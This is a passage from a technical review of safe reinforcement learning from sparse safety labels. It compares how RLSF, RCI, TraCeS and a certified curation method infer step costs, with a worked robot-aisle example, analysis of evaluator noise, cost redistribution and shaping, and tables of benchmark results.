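Evaluator mistakes limit how low the cutoff can go. If the evaluator labels a random share ε of unsafe trajectories safe, each state's p_safe becomes ε + (1 − ε)p_safe. At ε = 0.05, X rises from 0 to 0.05 and K from 0.17 to 0.21, because the mislabeled crashes contain skids too. The gap between them narrows only slightly, but X is now halfway to a cutoff of 0.10. At ε = 0.10, X reaches that cutoff and loses its cost. A designer who knows the error rate can adjust the cutoff with the same formula, raising it to 0.145 for ε = 0.05. False alarms lower p_safe instead. If the evaluator rejected half of the safe runs, K would fall from 0.17 to 0.08 and have a cost again.

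Real mistakes are unlikely to be random. Suppose five of the 40 crashes are light scrapes, which the model represents as a separate state, and the evaluator misses two of those and nothing else. The overall error rate is still 5%, but p_safe for the scrape state is 0.40. RLSF's cutoff of 1/2 would give that state a cost, but a cutoff of 0.10 or 0.145 would not.

### States with few visits

A low cutoff also requires enough visits to distinguish a small p_safe from zero. If one skid in six ends in a recovery, ten visits to K contain no recovery 16% of the time, and K then gets a cost at any cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.10, the chance of a wrong cost is still about 8% after 48 visits but negligible after 480. If every state occurs only once, as is common when states are continuous, p_safe is always 0 or 1, so moving the cutoff has no effect.

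One way to handle both problems is to test whether evaluator mistakes alone could explain a state's safe labels. K has eight safe labels in 48 visits. If K were unsafe and the evaluator missed 5% of unsafe runs independently, eight or more safe labels would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so K can be cleared. A state with one safe label in six visits can't be cleared, because at least one miss would occur 26% of the time. This test leaves rarely visited innocent states with a cost, which is the cautious choice, and it still assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are random.

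Neural networks avoid the problem of single visits by averaging over similar states, but with averaging the guarantee no longer holds. If a network cannot distinguish K, B and X because all three involve wheel slip, it gives them the same p_safe, 16/108, or about 0.15. At RLSF's cutoff of 1/2, all three have a cost. At 0.10 none do, and the robot can crash without penalty. Chirra and colleagues mention the poor calibration of neural networks when they explain how RLSF chooses trajectories to label. A low cutoff is safe only if small probabilities are accurate, so lowering the cutoff from 1/2 to 0.10 gives up real protection.

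### RLSF's larger budget

To correct for overestimated costs, Chirra and colleagues left the cutoff alone and raised the budget from c_max to c_max + δ. If b(π) is the error from Proposition 3, the learned cost of policy π minus its true cost, the new constraint is equivalent to

true cost of π ≤ c_max + δ − b(π).

The safety guarantee holds only if δ ≤ b(π), and b is unknown. The researchers tried several values of δ in Car Circle, where they considered the overestimation comparatively large. Returns rose with δ, but the correction added a parameter to tune.

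This is a weaker remedy than a lower cutoff because it permits more cost everywhere without correcting the wrong costs. In the aisle, with c_max = 0 and δ = 1, the robot may drive through at a sensible speed on every run, for a learned cost of 1. It may also take the long way in two runs out of three and crash without braking in the third, which has the same learned cost but a true cost of 0.33. The larger budget doesn't help in a skid either, because perfect braking still adds as much learned cost as crashing. If a cutoff of 0.10 correctly isolates X, a budget of zero permits all the sensible trips and no crashes.

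### A small set of state labels

An evaluator could estimate b by judging some of the penalized visits one at a time. In the aisle, 138 of the 178 penalized visits are to innocent states. A random sample of 100 such visits would give an estimate of 1.38 for b, give or take about 0.15, so a cautious designer would set δ to about 1.2. But b depends on the policy that made those visits. For a robot that always takes the long way, b is 0, so any δ above 0 is too large.

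The same labels are more useful if they correct the predictions for the states themselves. A few labels on N, K and B would mark all three as safe for every policy. Kolesnikov and Lampert's few clicks per image class, described earlier, similarly corrected groups of similar image regions.

The designer could also use state labels to choose the cutoff. If 59 randomly chosen visits to unsafe states all have a p_safe below the cutoff, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such visits have a p_safe above it. Where 1% of steps are unsafe, an evaluator would have to judge about 5,900 random steps to find those 59 visits.

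### Calibrating whole trajectories instead

A designer who only needs to choose which trajectories to learn from can calibrate on trajectory labels. Burnwal and colleagues describe one way to choose, in which the policy imitates only trajectories whose total learned cost is below a threshold, although SafeMIL uses gradual weights instead. Comparisons between trajectories determine only the order of the total costs, so they give little guidance on where to set the threshold.

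In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) set such a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They first train a network to give each state a safety value, using only comparisons of short segments. The loss depends on sums over segments, so if two states always appear together, raising one value and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss. In their tests, rankings of whole trajectories were reliable, but the top 1% of individual steps overlapped by 39% to 92%, depending on the task and the random seed. They therefore use only the average value over each trajectory.

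To choose the threshold, the procedure draws 200 trajectories at random and checks whether each exceeded its cost budget. It starts with the top 15% of scores, which contain about 30 of the 200, and tests whether more than a quarter of that selection could be unsafe. If at most four of the 30 exceeded their budgets, the test passes at the 10% error level, and the procedure tries a lower threshold, stopping at the first failure. With probability at least 90%, it does not certify a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe. If the first test fails, it certifies nothing and uses a conservative selection instead.

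Four of the 15 simulated tasks received certificates. Policies that imitated the selected trajectories stayed within the budget on 12 tasks, the same number as policies that imitated all the truly safe trajectories. The guarantee covers the training set, not the policy. All the answers to questions came from a program with access to the true costs.

The certificate also does not limit how many safe trajectories the selection leaves out. In the aisle, selecting only the 52 runs without a skid would exclude everything unsafe, but it would also exclude every recovery, so a robot that imitated those runs would never learn to brake.

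One of Haroon and Fleming's control experiments complicates the case for clearing every precursor. In five tasks with speed limits, they trained policies by giving more weight to individual steps that looked safer than average. With the learned values, the policies stayed within a budget of 20. With exact values, at least one of the two versions tested exceeded the budget on every task, with costs of up to 235. Haroon and Fleming conclude that spreading the cost of a violation to neighboring states helped, because the exact per-step values change only at the violation and so provide little advance warning for this kind of training. But the second version, a discounted sum of future costs, provides that warning and did no better than the learned values, so they attribute the main problem to weighting single steps. A Lagrangian method adds up costs over the trajectory, so it doesn't need the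 cost function to provide advance warning.

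## Charging each step for the change in predicted risk

A Lagrangian method adds up costs over a whole trajectory, so a designer can move cost from one step to another without changing which policy is best, as long as every trajectory's total stays the same. *Redistributed cost* therefore divides a trajectory's single cost among its steps, in shares that add up to the original cost. A sequence model predicts after every step whether the trajectory will end in a violation. Each step's share is the change in that prediction, so it is positive if the predicted risk rises and negative if it falls.

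### Charges and refunds in the aisle

In the aisle example, the best prediction after each step is the crash rate among runs that began the same way. This rate is 0.40 at S, 0.57 at N, 0.83 at K and 0.60 at B, then 0 at G or 1 at X. On the long way, it falls to 0 at L.

| Trajectory | S | L or N | K | B | G or X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-L-G | 0.40 | −0.40 | | | 0 | 0 |
| S-N-G | 0.40 | 0.17 | | | −0.57 | 0 |
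| S-N-K-B-G | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.23 | −0.60 | 0 |
| S-N-K-B-X | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.23 | 0.40 | 1 |
| S-N-K-X | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.26 | | 0.17 | 1 |

S, N and K are innocent, so each of their charges, taken alone, is over-penalization. But the charges cancel out if the robot reaches G. With a budget of zero, the robot may therefore take either route, and may even skid if it always recovers, whereas label copying permitted only the long way.

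The refunds also restore the incentive to brake. From the skid, braking and holding the brake has a total cost of −0.83, and not braking has a total cost of 0.17. The difference is exactly 1, as under the true costs, whereas the two totals were equal under copied labels. For the robot that releases the brake in 60% of cases, braking has an average total cost of −0.23, which is 0.40 less than not braking and again matches the true difference.

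The refund for the aisle comes one step after the charge. At S, the next step's share is 0.17 for entering the aisle and −0.40 for taking the long way, so a learner that looks only one step ahead would still avoid the aisle. Including the 0.57 refund at G, both routes total −0.40.

The cost of a step also depends on the state it starts from. Reaching G costs 0 from L, −0.57 from N and −0.60 from B. A cost model whose only input is the current state has to average over the different ways of reaching it, which gives G a cost of −0.29 and X a cost of 0.24. A sensible trip through the aisle then costs 0.28 in total, so a budget of zero rules it out again. Adding the action as an input solves this in the example, because there is only one way to reach each state in which the robot makes a choice. In larger tasks, the cost model needs the previous step as well.

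### From delayed rewards to costs

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to redistribute a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode, giving each step a share. The paper proves that the best shares for a given policy are the differences between consecutive Q-values, where a Q-value is the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state. With these shares, the expected sum of all later shares is zero, so a learner can judge an action by its immediate share alone. Of 52 Atari games, the method learned faster than the same algorithm without redistribution in 32 and more slowly in 20. In Bowling, where the reward arrives at the end, it averaged 192 points, compared with 56 without redistribution.

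In the aisle, the immediate shares rank braking above not braking, holding the brake above releasing it, and sensible driving above speeding. They also rank the long way above the aisle, which is right only for a robot that drives as badly as the one in the 100 runs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues keep updating the shares as the policy improves, but *Redistribution-based Cost Inference* (RCI), which Gelo and colleagues built on this idea, computes them once from a fixed dataset.

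In RCI, an evaluator marks the first violation in each unsafe run, and the run ends there. The trajectory's cost C is 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. A recurrent network predicts this cost from the states and actions so far. If Ĉ_t is its prediction after step t, the share of step t is

c̃_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1} + δ_t, with Ĉ_{−1} = 0.

The compensation term δ_t is zero except at the last step T, where it equals C − Ĉ_T. Summing the shares cancels the predictions and leaves only C, however poor the predictions were.

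Theorem 1 follows because redistribution preserves each trajectory's total cost, and therefore each policy's expected cost. The original and redistributed problems thus have the same feasible policies and the same best policy. They also have the same Lagrangian objective for every policy and multiplier.

The theorem does not show that the shares of the cost go to the right steps, because it also covers a network that always predicts 0 or always predicts 1. If the network always predicted 0, the compensation term would put the whole cost on the last step. If it always predicted 1, S would get a charge of 1, which would be cancelled at the end of every safe run.

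The loss that Gelo and colleagues print does not settle the matter either, because it is the squared error of the final prediction only:

loss = E[(Ĉ_T − C)²].

In the aisle, a network can minimize this by recognizing X, whatever it predicts at N, K and B. Training will produce the values 0.40, 0.57, 0.83 and 0.60 only if it compares the prediction after every step with the final outcome. Arjona-Medina and colleagues require this for shares based on differences, and RCI may do the same in practice, since it uses their method.

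They also warn that a late state can "explain away" an outcome. If the last state is enough to predict the reward, the network may not use the earlier actions that earned it, and those actions get no credit. For a cost model, this would be the ideal result, since X would get the whole cost and the innocent states would get none.

RCI instead aims to make future cost easier to predict. Its evaluator already supplies the time of the violation, so the recorded runs come with their true costs, but a network learns more easily from many small shares of a cost than from a rare 1 at the end of a run. RCI therefore spreads each cost backward. This charges innocent states, and RCI relies on later refunds to offset those charges.

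The data must still contain runs that receive those refunds. Without the eight recoveries, the prediction rises from 0.43 at S to 0.65 at N and 1 at K, then stays at 1, so the skid gets a charge of 0.35 and the crash gets none.

### Discounting and clipping

Theorem 1 uses sums without a discount factor. Gelo and colleagues nevertheless define a trajectory's cost with one and use one to train the network that predicts future returns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume γ = 1. With γ below 1, the shares add up to

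Σ γ^t c̃_t = γ^T C + (1 − γ) Σ_{t<T} γ^t Ĉ_t.

The term γ^T C is the true discounted cost. The rest is an extra cost for every step the agent spends at a predicted risk above zero, even if nothing happens. With γ = 0.99, the extra cost is 0.004 for the long way, 0.010 for a sensible trip and 0.024 for a recovery. Even these small amounts leave no feasible policy under a budget of zero. The extra cost is larger in longer tasks. For example, it is 0.32 for a run that begins with 100 steps at a predicted risk of 0.5 and then ends safely. Discounting thus brings back over-penalization, especially for long recoveries.

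Charging each step after the first Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1}/γ removes the extra cost, because the discounted shares then add up to exactly γ^T C. Apart from a constant factor, this is *potential-based shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal, and that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other addition that depends only on the transition guarantees this for every environment.

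Two details matter more for costs than for rewards. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), shaping changes a trajectory's total by γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The starting term, Φ(s_0), is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which one earns the most reward. It can change whether a policy meets a fixed cost budget, so the designer has to add the term back, as RCI does by charging S 0.40, or adjust the budget. The potential must also be zero in terminal states, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A designer who kept the true cost of 1 at X and also gave X a potential of 1 would count each crash almost twice.

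Clipping, which sets all refunds to zero, does more damage. Low and colleagues point out that widely used safety simulators have only nonnegative costs, so a designer might clip to fit an existing algorithm. RCI's formula does not clip. In the aisle, clipping would raise the cost of the long way to 0.40, a sensible trip to 0.57 and a recovery to 0.83, so no route would fit a budget of zero. In the skid, perfect braking would still cost 0 and crashing 0.17, but braking would have an expected cost of 0.24 for the robot that releases the brake in 60% of cases. Not braking would have a lower expected cost than braking for any robot that releases the brake in more than about 42% of its attempts.

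Clipping also turns noise into cost. If the predicted risk alternates between 0.10 and 0.11 over 1,000 steps, the rises and falls normally cancel. With clipping, the falls count as zero, so the 500 rises add up to 5, which is five times the cost of a crash.

### RCI's results and its risk map

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on HighwayEnv, a driving simulator, and Safe-FetchReach, in which a robot arm has to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. They generated 5,000 episodes for each with policies that pursued reward and ignored safety. For the main highway results, they mixed such episodes with an equal number of random ones. A violation on the highway meant coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle.

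All methods used the same training algorithm, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The *Reward-Only* baseline ignored costs. *Sparse* put a cost of 1 on the step where the violation occurred and 0 on all others. *Hazard* was the classifier described earlier, which partly copies labels.

RCI had fewer violations than Sparse and Hazard in both environments. Gelo and colleagues report a roughly fivefold reduction but don't say against which baseline. Since Sparse used correct costs with no over-penalization, the comparison suggests that accurate costs are not enough if the learner rarely receives them.

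The evidence that RCI avoids excess caution is weaker. On the highway, its return did not differ significantly from the unconstrained baseline's (p = 0.35), but with five training runs per method, a test could easily miss a real drop in return. Gelo and colleagues also selected the policy with the fewest violations for each method, so the comparison gives little information about how much reward each method could have earned at a given level of safety.

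RCI kept its advantage on data from reward-seeking policies, random actions and a mixture of both. It was also more robust to two kinds of label errors, which moved the recorded violation by up to 15 steps in either direction or reversed the labels of 20% of trajectories.

The aisle example suggests why reversed labels do limited harm. If 20% of labels flip at random, a predicted risk of V becomes 0.2 + 0.6V. The charge at S rises slightly, from 0.40 to 0.44. Between S and the final step, all charges and refunds shrink by 40% but keep their signs, and the total charge for braking is still 0.6 lower on average than for crashing.

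Gelo and colleagues also plotted the predicted future cost at different positions on the road. With Sparse, it was near zero everywhere except at the violation, while with RCI it rose gradually as the car approached traffic, and the high-cost regions extended backward along the approach corridors. They consider this a merit and say it confirms that the method recovers "meaningful temporal causality".

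The wider map is reasonable as a forecast, because even with the true costs, an accurate forecast would be high wherever the recorded drivers usually went on to a violation. Sparse's low values close to other vehicles are therefore more likely a failure to learn than precision. But a driver in an approach corridor can often still brake or change lanes, so much of the corridor is probably innocent, and the high risk there reflects reckless driving in the data. The claim about causality also conflicts with a limitation Gelo and colleagues state, that the method finds statistical associations and identifies risky situations, not the actions that cause harm.

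The map cannot show whether these innocent positions make the policy too cautious, because it leaves out the refunds given when predicted risk falls. A better test would compare the predicted cost of braking with the predicted cost of driving on from the same position.

The policies' behavior is somewhat concerning. Under a strict budget, the highway policy kept large following distances and left the highway, and the robot arm avoided the hazard but did worse at its task. Under looser budgets, both policies made progress towards their goals. Excess charges could explain the caution, but so could a dataset with too many unsafe runs.

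The budgets are hard to reconcile with Theorem 1. Gelo and colleagues set them at the 10th to 50th percentiles of the recorded trajectories' costs. Without discounting, each trajectory's cost is 0 or 1, so every percentile would normally be 0 or 1. The budgets instead tighten gradually, so the experiments appear to have used discounted totals, which the theorem does not cover.

### Step scores that cannot exceed 1

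TraCeS, Low and colleagues' method, divides a probability, rather than a cost, among the steps. A recurrent network estimates P_t, the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable after step t. The score of a step is the ratio P_t/P_{t−1}, so multiplying all the scores gives the probability for the whole trajectory, as in product pooling. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its score, so a score of 1 gives a cost of 0 and a score of 0.5 gives a cost of 0.69.

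TraCeS keeps every score between 0 and 1, so P_t can never rise. If the network predicted the final outcome in the aisle, the probability of safety would be 0.17 at K and 0.40 at B. Rising from 0.17 to 0.40 would require a score of 2.4, and then reaching G would require a score of 2.5. With scores capped at 1, the best fit gives the skid, braking and a completed recovery the same probability of safety, 0.32.

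A robot that recovers therefore keeps a total cost of 1.15, even though it reached G safely. Under the cap, the robot still has an incentive to brake, because braking adds no further cost and crashing adds a large one. But no negative cost offsets the costs of N and K, so the aisle still has a higher total cost than the long way, even for a robot that drives carefully.

Low and colleagues defend the cap by arguing that later actions usually cannot undo an unsafe one, and their lay summary describes the method as designed for irreversible violations, such as a crash. This argument holds for violations but not for risk, which can fall again. For example, a skidding robot is at high risk, but braking can reduce that risk.

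### Outcome labels and prefix labels

The cap is harmless if the model is trained on prefix labels instead of outcome labels. An *outcome label* records at each step how the run will end, while a *prefix label* records only whether a violation has happened yet. A prefix label can change from "no violation yet" to "violation" but never back, so a model that predicts prefix labels never needs a score above 1.

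In the aisle example, an evaluator who judges every prefix approves all those that end before X, including those from the 40 crashes. The model fits these labels perfectly with a score of 1 for S, N, K and B and a score of 0 for X. Only the crash has a cost, as in the true cost function. Taking safe examples from the beginning of an unsafe run, as described earlier, works for the same reason.

Prefix labels can also break the tie in the 92 runs without recoveries. Suppose the evaluator labels the run so far after every two states. In the 12 runs where the robot braked and then crashed, the prefix S-N-K-B is labeled safe, which shows that neither K nor B is unsafe. If all 40 robots had gone straight from the skid to the crash, these labels would not help, because none would fall between K and X.

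The same network produces different costs depending on which labels it is trained on. Outcome labels teach it the old policy's risk, so it gives early warning but also charges innocent states. If it is trained on prefix labels instead, it learns what has already happened, so it doesn't charge innocent states but gives no warning. Redistribution with prefix labels would put the entire cost on X.

RCI's experiments use outcome labels. The main TraCeS experiments use prefix labels, with a verdict every 20 steps in eight tasks and every 5 steps in four shorter ones. These verdicts are less informative than those in the aisle, because a prefix can contain up to 25 unsafe steps and still pass.

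Low and colleagues also tried labeling each run only once, at the end, with 5,000 labeled runs per task. The label applies only to the product of all the scores, not to the prediction after each step, so in the aisle the eight recoveries would still force K's score up to 1. The average cost stayed below 25 in two of the four tasks, but was 26.6 in a third and 50.8 in HalfCheetah.

Less frequent verdicts had mixed effects. With 1,000 labeled runs per task, Low and colleagues increased the interval between verdicts from 20 steps to 100. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the average return fell from 1,657 to 1,380 and the cost rose from 22.6 to 28.0. They suggest that having fewer safe prefixes for comparison makes it harder for the model to separate behavior that causes violations from behavior that merely occurs alongside them. But in Ant, the return rose from 2,522 to 2,803 and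 the cost fell slightly.

They also measured over-penalization more directly than most work in this field. For each trajectory, they divided the average learned cost of steps with no true cost by the average learned cost of all steps. The ratio is 0 if there is no over-penalization and 1 if harmless steps get the same average learned cost as all steps. They report ratios below 1 and learned costs that usually peak near when the total passes the tolerance.

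However, a ratio below 1 is easy to achieve. In a crash without braking (S-N-K-X), label copying gives costs of 0, 1, 1 and 1, for a ratio of 0.89. RCI's charges on the same run give a ratio of 1.11, because no refund offsets the charges on S, N and K. The measure is useful for comparing methods like TraCeS and label copying, but it would make redistributed cost look worse than it is.

### How strict the TraCeS constraint is

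TraCeS requires at least a fraction d of the policy's trajectories to be acceptable, and Low and colleagues set d = 0.9. Standard algorithms need a sum of costs instead of a product of scores, so the method takes logarithms and requires

E[Σ −log(score)] ≤ −log d ≈ 0.105.

By Jensen's inequality, a policy that meets this condition also meets the original one, as far as the model's estimates are right. The reverse does not hold, so the method can reject acceptable policies. Theorem 4.5 bounds the gap. If p is the predicted probability that a trajectory is acceptable, and p is never below ε, then

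log E[p] − E[log p] ≤ Var(p)/(2ε²).

The new condition can be strict. Suppose the model gives every safe run a probability of 1 and every crash a probability of e^{−7}, the lowest score it allows for one step. The new condition permits crashes in only 1.5% of runs, compared with 10% under the original. At a crash rate of 10%, the true gap is 0.59 and the theorem's bound is about 54,000. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and present it as a worst-case diagnostic.

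Small errors on innocent steps also add up over a long task. Without discounting, a score of 0.9999 on each of 1,000 safe steps gives a total cost of 0.1, which is nearly the whole allowance.

### Results against RLSF

Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with RLSF on eight tasks, using the same kind of sparse labels for both. Only RLSF had access to the tolerance of 25. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

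| Task | Return, TraCeS | Return, RLSF | Cost, TraCeS | Cost, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 43.2 | 41.9 | 16.2 | 1.6 |
| Point Circle 2 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Car Circle 1 | 17.4 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 33.8 |
| Car Circle 2 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 20.2 |
| Ant | 2,885 | 2,221 | 19.5 | 5.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,373 | 2,469 | 22.4 | 0.5 |
| Hopper | 1,611 | 1,578 | 17.1 | 20.4 |
| Walker2d | 2,211 | 2,798 | 24.1 | 0.3 |

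TraCeS had the higher return in six of the eight tasks and kept its average cost below the limit of 25 in all of them. RLSF's average cost was less than half the limit in five tasks, which is consistent with over-penalization, and in three of those its return was lower than that of TraCeS. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, however, RLSF had the higher return with almost no cost, so a low cost doesn't reliably indicate excess caution. PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs also had an average cost of only 2.1 in HalfCheetah, with a return of 3,008.

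In the two Point Circle tasks, TraCeS also used more labeled trajectories (5,830 and 5,465) than RLSF (3,244 and 3,422). When Low and colleagues limited TraCeS to 3,000, its returns fell to 40.6 and 39.9, no better than RLSF's. RLSF's rule for copying labels also does not suit a tolerance of 25, as explained earlier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of step scores.

Low and colleagues tested the effect of noise by reversing 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in four tasks, each with 1,000 labeled runs. Returns generally fell. In AntRun, the average return dropped from 494 without noise to 364 at 10% and 310 at 20%. They conclude that the method tolerates moderate noise and becomes more cautious as noise increases. In Hopper, however, the average cost was 33.9 at 5% noise and 49.0 at 20%, so caution did not always keep the policy within the limit.

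The loss of reward may occur because wrong verdicts add cost even to safe trajectories. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, a well-calibrated model gives a perfectly safe trajectory only a 90% chance of a safe verdict. Without discounting, the trajectory's total cost is −log 0.9, which uses up the entire allowance. If 20% are wrong, the cost rises to 0.22, about twice the allowance, and no policy can satisfy the constraint. A designer who knew the error rate could lower d to compensate.

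The study with a human annotator was much smaller. Each method was trained three times, with 100 labeled runs each time. The annotator then judged 30 new runs per method without knowing which method had produced them. The simulated robot stayed upright in 20 of the 30 runs with TraCeS and 15 of the 30 with RLSF, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
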